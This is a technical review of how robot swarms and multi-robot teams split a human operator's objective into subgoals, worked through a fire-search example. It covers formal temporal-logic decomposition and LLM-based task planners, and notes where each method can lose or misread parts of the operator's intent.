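# Who holds the goal when a robot swarm divides up a human objective

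## What it means for a group of robots to have a goal

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate through local sensing and short-range messages, with no central controller. A multi-robot team is a group of robots, often of different kinds, that receive explicit tasks from a planner or divide them up by negotiation. In both cases a human operator has one objective for the whole group, and some mechanism has to turn it into actions for each robot. The mechanism may be a formula split into parts, a plan from a language model, an auction of tasks, a separate reward for each robot, or a set of simple rules that every robot runs. These mechanisms differ in where the objective is stored. In some, a planner stores it in full and can compare it with the robots' progress, while in others no machine stores it and only the operator knows the complete objective.

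### Swarms and teams

Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, defined the field as the study of how to design large numbers of relatively simple robots so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from their interactions with each other and their surroundings. By Şahin's criteria, the robots are autonomous and numerous, belong to a few homogeneous groups, do the task badly or not at all when alone, and sense and communicate only locally. Robot soccer teams mostly fall outside this definition because somebody assigns each player a role before the match. Şahin does allow the operator to load a common program onto every robot through a global channel, provided the robots do not use it to coordinate, so one operator can program a whole swarm that has no central controller.

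Engineers program a swarm one robot at a time but want a behaviour of the whole, as Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) point out in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*. The behaviour they want is emergent. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) takes this to mean a global pattern that nobody explicitly programmed, that results from local interactions, and that some observer finds interesting. Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni (2020), in *Reflections on the future of swarm robotics*, call the step from single robot to swarm the micro-macro problem and consider it probably the hardest part of the field. According to *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (2019), nobody can trace a swarm's collective choice back to any individual robot.

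In a team, by contrast, a person can usually name each robot's job. Farrell and colleagues imagine a nuclear plant where a robotic arm examines a piece of debris while a mobile robot monitors the arm and repairs it if it malfunctions. Teams can also be large, and warehouse operators already use one central planner to route hundreds of mobile robots. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) describes the trade-off between central planning and swarming. A central planner can compute near-optimal assignments, and engineers can check its behaviour against a formal specification, but it is prone to failure when communication is lost. A swarm tolerates that loss, but its assignments are much less optimal and engineers can verify much less of its behaviour.

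Some designs fall between central planning and swarm behaviour. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), a "brain" robot chooses the group's overall path, while the ground robots deal with small obstacles on their own. Zhou and Hunt propose a fleet that is normally centrally planned but switches to swarm behaviour under stress, then returns to central planning afterwards. They have tested this only in simulation, and only when the planner runs out of computing time.

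People use the word "swarm" more loosely than all this suggests. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, found no agreed definition and drew up their own checklist. A flock of starlings meets it, but a drone light show, which engineers tend to call a swarm, does not, because the drones lack agency of their own and follow external control. The checklist also excludes robots that are aware of the group's goal and work towards it together. Şahin's criteria don't exclude such robots, and doing so seems too strict for engineering purposes, but it is a reminder that a group can produce a useful result without any of its members storing a description of that result.

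Biologists first met this puzzle in social insects, which seem to work alone while the colony's activity looks coordinated, as Theraulaz and Bonabeau recount in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (1999). The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé explained this in 1959 with stigmergy, in which the trace one insect's work leaves in the environment prompts further work. Martinoli's *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity* records that Gerardo Beni, Susan Hackwood and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" in 1989 for simulated robots. The phrase "swarm robotics" followed in 1991. Early experimenters wanted to know whether stigmergy would work for machines. The European Swarm-bots project (2001–2005) built up to 20 robots that could physically join together, and in 2014 the small, cheap Kilobot made experiments with a thousand robots possible. *Roadmap for Animate Matter* (2024)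 still found no commercial applications of swarm robotics.

### A building search

Suppose a fire officer sends a group of robots into a damaged building to search for casualties. Nobody may enter a room before it has been checked for gas, and the exit must stay clear. Some robots carry gas sensors and sample the air from the doorway. Others carry cameras and enter the rooms.

The officer's intent is everything the officer wants to happen, including conditions nobody stated, such as that a robot should not drive over an injured person to reach the next room. The specification is the written form a machine works from, which may be a formula, a score, a prompt or a set of tasks. It nearly always leaves out part of the intent. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a 2001 survey of how software engineers handle objectives, van Lamsweerde observes that goals are usually implicit, so engineers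 have to draw them out by asking why and how.

Decomposition splits the specification into subgoals, such as "check the rooms on the second floor for gas". Task allocation then decides which robot takes which subgoal. A local rule, by contrast, is a fixed mapping from what a robot senses and hears nearby to what it does, such as "if no robot has marked this doorway as checked, turn away". A swarm may run entirely on such rules, without a list of subgoals or an allocation step.

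The officer's three instructions look alike on paper, but they make different demands on the group.

Under the gas rule, a gas robot has to check room 12 before a camera robot drives into it. The camera robot can carry out its own task perfectly (enter, look, report) and still break the rule if no gas robot has checked the room first. It therefore needs a message or a mark on the door showing that the check has been done.

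When robots search for casualties, each robot's finds add to a total, and it makes no difference which robot contributes. Researchers often write a swarm's objective as a sum of this kind. *Show me what you want* (2023), a study of automatic swarm design with 20 robots, includes a mission in which the robots must gather inside a black circle of 30 cm radius. The score is the number of robots in the circle after 180 seconds. In a second mission the robots must gather as quickly as possible, and the score adds up the number in the circle at every time step. Robots that wander and arrive just before the end would get full marks under the first score and poor marks under the second. The study assumes that its scores accurately represent the behaviour its designers want, which is reasonable in a laboratory. A fire officer who writes "number of casualties found" has chosen the first kind of score,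 but very probably wanted the casualties found quickly, which the second kind rewards.

Keeping the exit clear is a condition on the whole group and is not part of any searching robot's task. Ten robots with low batteries may each take the shortest way out and together block the door. Such unwanted emergent behaviour can break a safety rule even when every robot works as designed. Under Van Lamsweerde's test, a set of subgoals properly refines a goal only if satisfying all of them is sufficient to satisfy the goal. "Search room 1", "search room 2" and so on fail this test, because the robots could finish every room with the exit jammed. Somebody has to add a subgoal about the exit and find a robot that can take it on.

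### Three roles in holding the goal

People who say that a group of robots "has" a goal may mean that some part of the system represents the objective, that some part can detect when the group is not meeting it, or that someone or something can change it. These roles are separable, and a component can represent the objective without being able to detect failure or change the goal.

In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002), Letier and van Lamsweerde worked out when an engineer may make a single component responsible for a goal. Among other conditions, the component must be able to monitor the variables that the goal refers to and control the variables that it constrains. In their mine pump example, the controller reads a high-water signal and a low-water signal from two sensors and sets a switch. It can be responsible for the rule "when the high-water signal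 is on, turn the switch on", but not for "when the water is high, the pump motor runs", because it does not monitor the water level or control the motor.

Now suppose an engineer stores that second sentence in the controller's memory anyway, so that the controller represents the real objective word for word. If the high-water sensor sticks, the mine floods and the controller cannot detect the failure, because everything it can read looks normal. The engineer, not the controller, still decides whether "high" ought to mean half a metre lower. The controller can act on the objective by operating the switch, but it cannot revise the objective.

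Letier and van Lamsweerde also consider a controller that cannot sense the water level and leaves the switch on permanently, which guarantees that the switch is on whenever the water is high. They do not accept this as a solution because it restricts the controller's behaviour more than the goal requires. Similarly, a camera robot that cannot receive the results of gas checks could always satisfy the gas rule by staying in the corridor, but it would then find nobody.

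The wording of an objective also affects whether failure can be detected. If the officer asks only that the robots search every room eventually, no observer can catch them failing, because they might still search the last room later. Letier and van Lamsweerde count this as a separate reason why a component cannot take on a goal. If the officer adds "within forty minutes", detecting failure requires only a clock and a reliable list of the rooms searched.

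It would be convenient if one could watch the robots and infer where the objective sits. Vega and Nowzari give a good reason to doubt it. They describe six objects travelling evenly around a circle and offer four arrangements that could lie behind the same motion:

- The six are parts of one rigid object that rotates.
- They are separate objects that outside forces push around, with no reaction to each other.
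- They are robots with a one-bit sensor, which turn one way when they see another robot ahead and the other way when they do not.
- They are robots with a controller that an engineer designed for circling, with the centre of the circle as a given target.

In the last arrangement, an engineer who wants the circle three metres further east can edit the target. The one-bit robots also form a circle, which is their goal in the everyday sense, but they contain no target position that the engineer could edit.

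For the building search, the objective could sit in any of these places, and in several at once:

- The operator has the intent, including the parts that nobody wrote down.
- The written specification contains whatever the operator and the engineers managed to state.
- A central planner can store the specification next to the current list of tasks and compare the two, for as long as reports reach it.
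- Every robot can carry a copy of the whole objective, which survives a loss of contact, although the robots may come to disagree about how much of it they have achieved.
- Individual utilities, the functions that single robots maximise, contain the objective indirectly, through the designer's bet that robots with high scores of their own will also produce a high score on the team objective, the function that rates the whole group.
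- Local rules need not state the objective anywhere, in which case it survives only in the designer's reasons for choosing them.

### Misspecification and drift

A group of robots can depart from the operator's intent through misspecification or drift. Misspecification is a gap between intent and specification that exists before the robots start, while drift is a gap between intent and behaviour that opens or grows during the mission.

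Letier and van Lamsweerde give an example of misspecification from aviation. Engineers want reverse thrust available when an aircraft is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot monitor that directly, so they substitute a condition that a sensor can report, that the wheels are turning, and assume that the two always occur together. But on a wet runway an aircraft can aquaplane, moving on a film of water without its wheels turning. An autopilot that follows its specification exactly will then withhold reverse thrust. The false assumption was written down before take-off, and a careful reader could have found it then.

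The planner's and the robots' versions of a goal can drift apart even when the original specification is correct. Suppose they begin a building search with the same correct specification and task list, and one subgroup goes down to the basement, out of radio range. Zhou and Hunt treat such a loss of contact as an expected result of working indoors or underground, not as a malfunction. While the subgroup coordinates locally, its position estimates drift, its maps go out of date, and its record of who is doing what diverges from the planner's. The longer the separation lasts, the more there is to reconcile afterwards. In the basement, the robots find the way to the boiler room blocked and leave it for a group with access from the other stairwell. The planner hasn't heard about the change and still lists the boiler room as theirs. Both records were right when the robots lost contact, but now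 nobody is searching the boiler room. A better-worded specification would not have prevented this. Somebody has to compare the two lists during the mission, and neither the planner nor the subgroup can see the other's.

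## Splitting a mission with formal logic

Under van Lamsweerde's test, satisfying all the subgoals must be enough to satisfy the goal. This is hard to check for a mission written in English, but a computer can check it once an engineer has written the mission in a formal language. Control theorists have worked out which missions pass the test and what an engineer can do about those that fail.

### Writing the mission down and cutting it up

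An automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, with one state marked as the start. Each arrow is labeled with an event, and the group obeys the mission as long as its events follow the arrows. In the gas rule for room 12, *e1* means "robot 1 checks the room for gas" and *e2* means "robot 2 drives in with its camera". The automaton for this rule has three states. Event *e1* leads from the start to the second state, and *e2* leads from the second to the third. The robots may therefore do nothing, do *e1* alone, or do *e1* and then *e2*. No arrow for *e2* leaves the start, so robot 2 may not enter before the check.

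A temporal logic formula can express the same kind of rule. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", so the gas rule becomes "not *e2* until *e1*". The usual "until" also requires the check to happen eventually, which the automaton does not. Many planning tools first translate the formula into an automaton.

To get each robot's part, the engineer lists the events that the robot performs or observes and deletes all the others from the mission. This operation, called natural projection, removes the unlisted events from a sequence. In an automaton, it turns them into silent moves and merges the states that those moves connect. An event is private if it is on only one robot's list and common if it is on several.

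Karimadini and Lin (2009), in *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, test the result by recombining the parts and running them in parallel. A robot performs a private event whenever its own part allows it, but a common event happens only when every robot that has it on its list is ready, and they all perform it at once. The mission counts as decomposable if the recombined automaton is bisimilar to the original, meaning that each can match any event the other performs and can go on matching from whatever states the two have reached. Bisimilarity is stricter than permitting the same sequences of events, because two automata can do that even if one of them sometimes enters a state from which it can't finish the sequence.

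Karimadini and Lin prove that the recombined parts always allow every sequence the original mission permits. The recombined parts may also allow sequences that the mission forbids.

### Room 12

The gas rule is their simplest counterexample. If both events are private, robot 1's part consists of *e1* and robot 2's part consists of *e2*. When the parts run in parallel, they permit everything the mission permits plus two more sequences: *e2* alone, and *e2* followed by *e1*. The camera robot may drive into an unchecked room, and the gas robot may check it afterwards. Both robots have then met their subgoals, but the group has broken the rule. Neither robot could notice, because neither part specifies the order of the two events.

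If *e1* is also on robot 2's list, robot 2's part becomes "*e1*, then *e2*", and the recombined automaton is exactly the original. Karimadini and Lin get the same effect by inserting a common event between *e1* and *e2*, such as a go-ahead in which both robots take part.

On real robots, the common event is a radio message, which now carries the piece of the goal that projection deleted. In the mathematics, the message always arrives instantly, so Karimadini and Lin require moving robots to have enough communication range to stay connected. If the message is still lost, which can also happen in task allocation, robot 2 waits at the door. A false message is more dangerous. If robot 1 announces a check that it never completed, robot 2 will drive in, and its own part of the mission will look satisfied.

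### Which missions can be split

For two robots, Karimadini and Lin give four conditions that are together necessary and sufficient:

- **Choice.** If the mission offers a choice between a private event of one robot and a private event of the other, it must also allow both events, in either order. "Robot 1 or robot 2 goes down to the basement, but not both" fails, because each part allows its robot to go.
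- **Order.** If two such private events can follow one another, the reverse order must be allowed too, and whatever may come after one order may come after the other. The gas rule fails here.
- **Recombination.** If two permitted sequences share their first common event, the mission must also permit any mixture in which one robot follows the first sequence and the other robot follows the second.
- **Ambiguity.** If the same event can take a robot's part into two different states, both states must allow the same continuations.

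An example illustrates recombination and ambiguity. Suppose the fire officer allows two courses of action around the narrow exit corridor. In the first, robot 1 parks in the corridor, a start signal sounds and robot 2 stays out. In the second, the signal sounds while the corridor is empty and robot 2 drives in. Both robots hear the signal, but neither observes the other's movements, and the signal sounds the same to robot 2 in both cases. Robot 1 may therefore follow the first course while robot 2 follows the second, which puts both in the corridor, an outcome the officer never allowed. Or robot 1 may follow the second course while robot 2 follows the first, so the corridor is empty and robot 2 stays out for good. Letting robot 2 observe whether robot 1 has parked prevents both faults.

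If a mission meets every condition except the one on ambiguity, the team will still do nothing that the mission forbids, but it may get stuck before finishing something that the mission permits.

With more than two robots, the simplest method is to split off one robot at a time and apply the two-robot test at each step. If every step passes, the split is correct. But *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata* (Karimadini and Lin, 2011) gives a three-robot mission that can be split correctly even though this method fails, whichever robot is split off first. The paper's general conditions replace "private to one robot or the other" with a requirement on the whole team: for every choice between two events, and for every order of two events, at least one robot must have both on its list, unless the choice or the order makes no difference. The recombination check must consider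 all the robots' parts together, and the number of steps it takes grows exponentially with the number of robots. By the paper's formula, ten robots and a mission whose two longest branches have twenty states between them could require more than 10²⁶ steps in the worst case.

That check is impractical for a large fleet. Karimadini and Lin present the conditions mainly as guidance for designers, and this seems to be their best use. A designer can use them to work out which robot needs information about which event, and can do this for a single rule without computing the whole product.

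The 2009 work includes a mission carried out by three real ground robots. A call for help with a fire comes from Room 2. Robot 2, the firefighter, enters through a one-way door and has to come back through a heavy door that robots 1 and 3 can only open together. They open it, wait for robot 2 to return, and close it. Robot 2's part contains seven events, only three of which it shares with the others: the heavy door is open, robot 2 is back in Room 1, and the team resets for the next task. Robot 2 does not need to be told how the other two get into position.

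### Repairing the parts

When a split fails, the engineer can also leave the event lists alone and trim the parts. Rodrigues da Silva, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Combined Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches*, automate this with counterexamples. Their program works in a loop:

1. It projects the mission onto each robot.
2. It checks whether the parts together can produce a sequence outside the mission.
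3. If so, it takes one such sequence, deletes each robot's share of it from that robot's part, and checks again.

The program learns an assumption about how robot 2 behaves. It then checks separately that robot 1's part satisfies the mission under this assumption and that robot 2's part fulfils the assumption. This avoids building the enormous combined automaton.

This check is looser than bisimilarity because the team's joint behaviour must stay inside the mission but need not cover all of it, so the program can delete some behaviour. When both events in the Room 12 example are private, the offending sequence is "robot 2 drives in". If robot 2's part includes any entry, robot 2 can enter before the gas check, so the only safe parts are those in which it never enters. Deleting behaviour cannot replace the missing message, so the result is the camera robot that obeys the gas rule by staying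 in the corridor.

Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues do let robots exchange messages, as pairs of request and response events. In their warehouse example, two robots must pick up adjacent boxes, and one can ask the other to move its box out of the way. The projected parts passed the joint check the first time, so the example demonstrates the check but not the repair.

### Splitting the formula and the team together

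The methods so far start from a fixed list of who does what. *Fast Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Heterogeneous Teams* (Leahy, Jones and Vasile, 2020) instead computes which robots to group together while splitting the formula. It expresses missions in Capability Temporal Logic, whose basic unit is a task with a duration, a type of place, and a minimum number of robots with each capability. An officer could write "for ten minutes, at least one gas robot and two camera robots in every room marked as a ward", and combine such tasks with "and", "or", and timed versions of "always", "eventually" and "until".

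A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, assigns robots to the tasks. It looks for an assignment in which different branches of the formula use different robots. Each such branch becomes a mission for its own subteam, and the subteams plan in parallel. Closely interdependent tasks tend to stay within one subteam, so the subteams can carry out their missions correctly without exchanging messages.

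To let subteams plan separately, the program replaces some formulas with stricter ones. Suppose some robots must hold a fire door open until others have brought out a casualty, at some time between minute 10 and minute 20. If the two groups plan separately, the door robots cannot tell when the casualty is out, so the program replaces the "until" with two independent requirements based on fixed times. The door robots must hold the door for the full twenty minutes, and the others must bring the casualty out between minutes 10 and 20. Any plan that meets the stricter version also meets the original, but the door robots may hold the door up to ten minutes longer than necessary. Similarly, if two subteams must do something together "at some moment" in a period, the program makes both do it for the whole period.

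Leahy and colleagues used simulations on a grid of 25 places to compare planning for the whole team with planning after a split. They ran 100 random trials for each team size, with a limit of 120 seconds. They measured the time to find any workable plan and the time to find the plan with the most robots to spare. Spare robots are those beyond the required minimum, counted at the point in the mission where there are fewest of them.

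| Robots | Any plan: whole team / split (s) | Plan with most spares: whole team / split (s) | Spare robots: whole team / split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 / 0.96 | 7.81 / 1.02 | 0.88 / 0 |
| 20 | 3.51 / 3.38 | 120 / 5.42 | 0.79 / 0 |
| 30 | 5.30 / 2.56 | 120 / 22.58 | 0.87 / 0.01 |
| 40 | 6.56 / 7.43 | 120 / 120 | 0.89 / 0 |
| 50 | 20.65 / 11.78 | 120 / 120 | 0.88 / 0.33 |

All figures are averages. Splitting the mission made finding a first workable plan modestly faster, except at 40 robots, where it was slower. It made finding the plan with the most spare robots much faster at 20 and 30 robots, but the split plans had almost no spares. A score of zero means some task has exactly as many robots as it needs, so the mission ends if one of them breaks down. The solver does not consider spares when it assigns robots, and Leahy and colleagues suggest adding them to its cost function. The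 solver also ignores travel times, so it can create a subteam that has the right sensors but cannot reach its rooms by the deadline.

The language cannot express part of the officer's objective. Its tasks set only minimum numbers of robots, and it has no "not", so an extra robot in a room can never violate a formula. The officer can use it to order a search but not to write prohibitions such as "nobody enters before the gas check" or "keep the exit clear". Those would have to go elsewhere in the system, perhaps in the robots' motion controllers, where the guarantee for the formula does not cover them.

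### Hierarchies of formulas

Long formulas are hard for both people and computers to handle. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, Luo and Liu (2024) cite an earlier task, collecting five keys and opening five doors, where a laptop took about half an hour just to turn the formula into an automaton. They propose writing a mission as a tree of short formulas instead. The bottom level describes concrete actions, and each higher level treats each formula in the level below as a single step.

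One example task is "carry item a to its place, then fetch b and c in either order". Written as a single formula, it produces an automaton with 17 states and 102 transitions, while the tree produces several small automata with 8 states and 18 transitions in total. In simulation, the hierarchical planner found workable but not optimal plans for complex tasks with up to 30 robots in about three minutes, while the single-formula versions produced no automaton within an hour. Participants in a user study also found complex tasks easier to understand in the hierarchical form, which matters for supervision because operators need to understand a specification before they approve it.

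A specification that is easier to read can still be misread. Luo and Liu let a robot begin a later step before an earlier one is complete, as long as the later step does not finish first. In their example, a robot that can carry several items may pick up b before it has delivered a, which saves time and does no harm. Now suppose the officer's top line is "check room 12, then search it", and the search consists of crossing the threshold and then reporting. The camera robot could cross the threshold before the gas robot checks the room, then report after the check. This satisfies the tree, although most people reading the top line would think it forbids entering before the check. An explicit ban at the bottom level helps only in part, because each bottom-level formula applies only to the robots working on it at that moment. A robot that drives through room 12 for another task does not break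 the ban.

Some planners keep splitting the mission while it runs. *Reactive Temporal Logic Planning for Multiple Robots in Unknown Occupancy Grid Maps* (Kantaros, Malencia and Pappas, 2020) describes one that translates the formula into an automaton in advance and calculates how far each automaton state is from completion. During the mission, the robots use these distances to choose the next step and divide it into individual trips. If a newly discovered wall blocks a trip, they plan new ones. The proof that such a division is always possible covers only a fragment of the logic. But the robots keep using the whole objective during the mission, unlike robots that carry only their projected parts.

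### What the guarantee covers

For missions that pass the step-by-step split, Karimadini and Lin prove that if every robot's controller makes it follow its part exactly, the team follows the mission automaton exactly. No central computer has to coordinate the robots. The proof depends on the communication described above and on an accurate model of what each robot can do.

It also means the complete mission may exist only in the engineer's files once the robots leave. A robot can detect that its own part has stalled, for instance because a go-ahead never came, but it cannot detect that events it does not observe have happened in the wrong order. To change the mission, the engineer has to edit the automaton, repeat the test and reload the parts. Adding another mission is easier because the engineer can split it separately and combine each robot's new part with its old one.

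None of this compares the automaton with what the operator wanted. In the mission with the heavy door, the robots go to Room 2 because of a fire, and Karimadini and Lin's prose description requires robot 2 to accomplish its task there before it returns. The automaton has events for the call for help, the opening of the door, and robot 2's arrival in Room 2 and its return, but no event for putting out the fire. If robot 2 enters the room and leaves without fighting the fire, it can still satisfy its part of the specification, and the team can still satisfy the whole. This gap was already in the specification before it was split.

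## Splitting a mission with a language model

Formal decomposition can only split what somebody has written down. A large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that can turn an ordinary instruction into a plan, can also supply some of what the operator left unsaid. *SMART-LLM* (Kannan, Venkatesh and Min, 2023) gives the example of an instruction to close the laptop and watch TV in a dimly lit room, which does not mention the lamps. A language model can infer that somebody has to switch them off, but an automaton could not add that step unless an engineer had included the lamps in it. Nobody can prove that the model's subtasks together fulfil the instruction, so engineers test the plan for properties that are easier to check.

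### From a sentence to a list of subtasks

Kannan and colleagues' planner works in four stages, and many later planners use the same steps in some form. The first prompt contains the robots' skills, the objects in the environment, some worked examples and the instruction, and the LLM returns a list of subtasks. A second prompt adds what each robot can do and its limits, such as the heaviest object it can lift, and the LLM identifies which robots or groups of robots could do each subtask. In the third stage, the LLM assigns the subtasks and writes a program that calls the robots' built-in skills. In the fourth, the robots run the program.

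Kannan and colleagues wrote 36 household instructions to test such planners with teams of one to four simulated robots. They assume that the robots can carry out every instruction and define success by the final state of the objects, such as whether an apple has been washed and sliced. That suits housework, but a final state rarely shows the order of events. The building would look the same at the end whether a camera robot entered room 12 before or after the gas robot checked it.

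A more recent planner needs only one successful query to the LLM. Canh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *OSDAG*, put into the prompt the instruction, the objects each robot can reach, the actions each robot can perform, the current state of the objects and a strict output format. The LLM returns a numbered list. Each entry names a robot, an action, an object, a destination and the subtasks that must finish first. A small program accepts an entry only if

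*oᵢ* ∈ *S*(*μᵢ*) and *aᵢ* ∈ *A*(*μᵢ*) and *Dᵢ* ⊆ {1, …, *m*}.

Here *μᵢ* is the robot named in entry *i*. The object *oᵢ* must be in *S*(*μᵢ*), the set of objects this robot can reach, and the action *aᵢ* must be in *A*(*μᵢ*), the set of actions it can perform. *Dᵢ* lists the prerequisites by number, and each number must match an existing subtask. The program also rejects plans in which subtasks depend on each other in a circle. If a plan fails these checks, the LLM generates a new one under tighter constraints. Once a plan passes, a scheduler sends each robot its next subtask as soon as that subtask's prerequisites are complete.

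Suppose the LLM returns this plan for room 12 (leaving out the destinations):

| No. | Robot | Action | Object | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas robot | Sample the air | Room 12 | nothing |
| 2 | Camera robot | Enter and search | Room 12 | nothing |

The plan passes because both robots can reach the room and perform their actions, and an empty list of prerequisites contains no invalid numbers. The scheduler then starts both robots at once. The last cell should have contained a "1", but the rule only tests whether the listed prerequisites exist, not whether a necessary one is missing. It would also accept a plan with no entry about keeping the exit clear. It doesn't check destinations either, so in one of the test tasks, where robots put coloured cubes into matching bowls, a plan that put every cube into the wrong bowl would be valid.

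The LLM still got the prerequisites right most of the time. Canh and colleagues ran five tabletop tasks ten times each, with success rates between 80% and 100%. When they removed the prerequisite lists, every run failed, because robots reached for the same object or acted in the wrong order. The success rate was 80% on a task in which robots clearing a table had to open a drawer before putting things in it. A plan without the opening step would satisfy the validation rule, so whether a plan included it depended on the LLM and on the object states in its prompt. A much simpler prompt that asked for a flat sequence of actions succeeded 90% of the time on this task, but the robots took 48 seconds to carry out its plans instead of 26.

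*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai B and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how often a feasible plan is still a bad one. It scores plans separately for executability and correctness on 66 written tasks, with around 20 robots. Executability measures whether the robots are capable of what they have been assigned, and correctness measures whether an expert expected the plan to succeed. Plans from the best of eight models averaged 0.98 for executability and 0.91 for correctness. The two scores don't measure quite the same unit, but the gap suggests that a few plans in every hundred were within the robots' abilities and would still have failed.

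### Reviewers that have to agree

Other robots can also review the plan. In *D-VLC* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two drones and a mobile manipulator, a wheeled robot with an arm, each use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The lead robot proposes a plan and the others review it. The published prompts show exactly what each model has to do.

The leader must identify all the physical prerequisites of the task, use only operations listed among the robots' functions, and return a short list of subtasks, each naming an operation and an object, as in "find the clock". It may leave out any part of the task that the robots cannot do. Each reviewer then receives the instruction, the descriptions of all the robots and the discussion so far, and either approves the latest proposal or objects in at most 25 words. A reviewer may raise only new objections. If its objection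 is already in the discussion, it must approve, "even if the latest leader proposal has not fully resolved it". Zhou and colleagues included this rule to stop repeated objections from stalling the discussion.

The fire officer's instruction would probably be handled badly under these prompts. If no robot's list of functions includes sampling air, the leader may drop the gas check, and the reviewers may approve because the plan covers everything the robots can do. But the officer wanted nobody to go in without a gas check. "Keep the exit clear" does not fit the format well either, because it names nothing to find or operate. A reviewer could point out the omission once, but if the leader ignored the objection, the reviewer would have to approve the next version. The procedure has no step for passing an unresolved objection to the operator.

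As a safeguard, though, every robot keeps the original instruction with the list of subtasks, uses both in its later decisions, and checks completion against the instruction and the evidence from all the robots. In one simulated home, the team had to find a clock and the garage. After a drone found the clock, the search continued because the team had not yet found the garage. A drone then came to a closed door and asked the manipulator to open it, and the team found the garage.

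This check works best for things a robot can find and photograph. A picture taken at the end of a mission does not show whether the exit stayed clear throughout. The check also depends on the same kind of model that made the plan, and Zhou and colleagues report that misidentifying an object can lead to a task being wrongly judged complete.

In 30 simulated trials for each of five vision-language models, the teams succeeded in 76.7% to 90% of runs. A version that always explored the point with the greatest expected coverage succeeded in 66.7%. That comparison tests how robots choose where to explore, not whether the leader and reviewers split missions well.

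### Changing the plan during the mission

A plan made before the robots move goes wrong when something unexpected happens. *COHERENT* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a loop in which a central LLM proposes a subtask for one robot, that robot's own LLM chooses an action and reports the result, and the central LLM adjusts its next proposal. In the paper's example, the robots have to move an apple from a low coffee table to a high dining table. A robotic dog picks it up but cannot reach the high table, so a drone carries it across and a robotic arm puts it down.

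The loop completed 97.5% of 40 simulated tasks. A planner with a single central LLM completed 62.5%, and two versions in which the robots' LLMs exchanged messages completed 60% and 37.5%. When Liu and colleagues removed the record of earlier proposals and reports, the loop's success rate fell to 75% overall and from 100% to 47% on tasks that needed all three kinds of robot. They used a January 2024 version of GPT-4, so current models would probably do better with any of these designs.

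Borate and colleagues extended the idea to events nobody had planned for, and tested it on real robots. A central LLM allocates the work, while each robot's LLM writes the code for its own part and watches for events. In one test, a four-legged robot was carrying a green object when a person knocked the object off. Another robot reported the fall, and the central LLM changed the plan. A robot with an arm paused its own task, the four-legged robot sat down so that the arm could reach its back, and both then finished their original jobs. This worked in nine of ten trials. In the other, the steps of the new plan were in the wrong order.

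Each robot reports only the events it classifies as relevant, to avoid flooding the central LLM with messages. In another test, the robots correctly ignored a red object thrown in front of them. But if a robot wrongly classifies an event as irrelevant, the central LLM never receives a report of it and cannot correct the mistake. A camera robot that passes three parked robots near the exit might well treat them as irrelevant to a search for casualties.

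### One model or one per robot

*Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that a single central LLM is simple to set up but cannot correct itself mid-mission, and that its performance drops sharply as the number of robots grows. The survey also finds that planners that give every robot its own LLM, with no central one, need a lot of communication and often do worse. On a simulated benchmark called BoxNet1, one such planner succeeded in 25% of cases, against 82.5% for a hybrid of central and local planners. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2023) likewise found that hybrids produced the most successful plans and coped best with large teams.

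These results don't settle whether the objective should sit in one place or in many, because the systems also differ in how much feedback they use. The central LLM in the apple example corrects itself after every action, so the inability to do so comes from planning only once, not from planning centrally. The single-LLM planner in that experiment also completed only one more task than the better of the two dialogue versions, 25 against 24 out of 40. Canh and colleagues found that a dialogue planner matched the success rate of their own planner on four of five tasks. It failed the drawer task, for which it had not received the same information about the objects. It was also consistently slower, taking 64 to 206 seconds to produce a plan, while theirs took 9 to 14.

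A central LLM receives the whole plan, which helps it keep to the operator's intent. It might, for example, detect that no robot is covering the exit. A robot's own LLM has better information about the room in front of it and keeps working when the robot loses contact. Adding reviewers helps less if they all run the same model, because they may misread the instruction in the same way.

When the objective is a sentence in a prompt, an operator can find it and edit it in seconds. In one of Borate and colleagues' simulations, a user who had asked for food typed that they no longer wanted it, and the delivery robot took the food back. But the sentence has no fixed meaning for an engineer to inspect, because the model interprets it anew at every query, and two robots may interpret a word such as "clear" differently. It also matters which components still have the sentence once the robots are moving.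 In Canh and colleagues' planner, the LLM reads the instruction when it makes the plan, and the scheduler then works only from the list of subtasks, so it can't check the list against the instruction. In Zhou and colleagues' system, all three robots have a copy of the instruction and can make that check, but a correction from the operator would have to reach all three.

### Joining temporal logic to a language model

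Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, put part of the objective back into formulas. They call their fleet a swarm, although a central computer distributes the tasks, so by Şahin's criteria it is a multi-robot team. Its job is to respond to emergencies at a chemical plant, and planning works as follows:

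1. Robots photograph the site. Image recognition and an LLM label each thing they find as a task, such as a fire or a casualty, or as a resource, such as water or a valve.
2. Human experts have already translated written emergency plans into temporal logic. A program converts the formulas into automata and searches for a way to share the tasks among groups of robots without breaking the required order.
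3. For each task, the system retrieves the most similar case from a library of emergency plans. An LLM analyses the case, drafts a guide to which steps depend on which, and then writes several alternative sequences of subtasks. If the robots have not yet found a resource they need, the system adds a search for it.
4. An optimiser chooses one of the sequences and assigns its subtasks to individual robots.
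5. The operator can correct the labels, revise the LLM's plans, move work between robots and mark areas to search. Meanwhile the automaton tracks which tasks are complete and whether the mission can still finish.

The LLM therefore plans the steps within a task, while the formulas control the order of the tasks.

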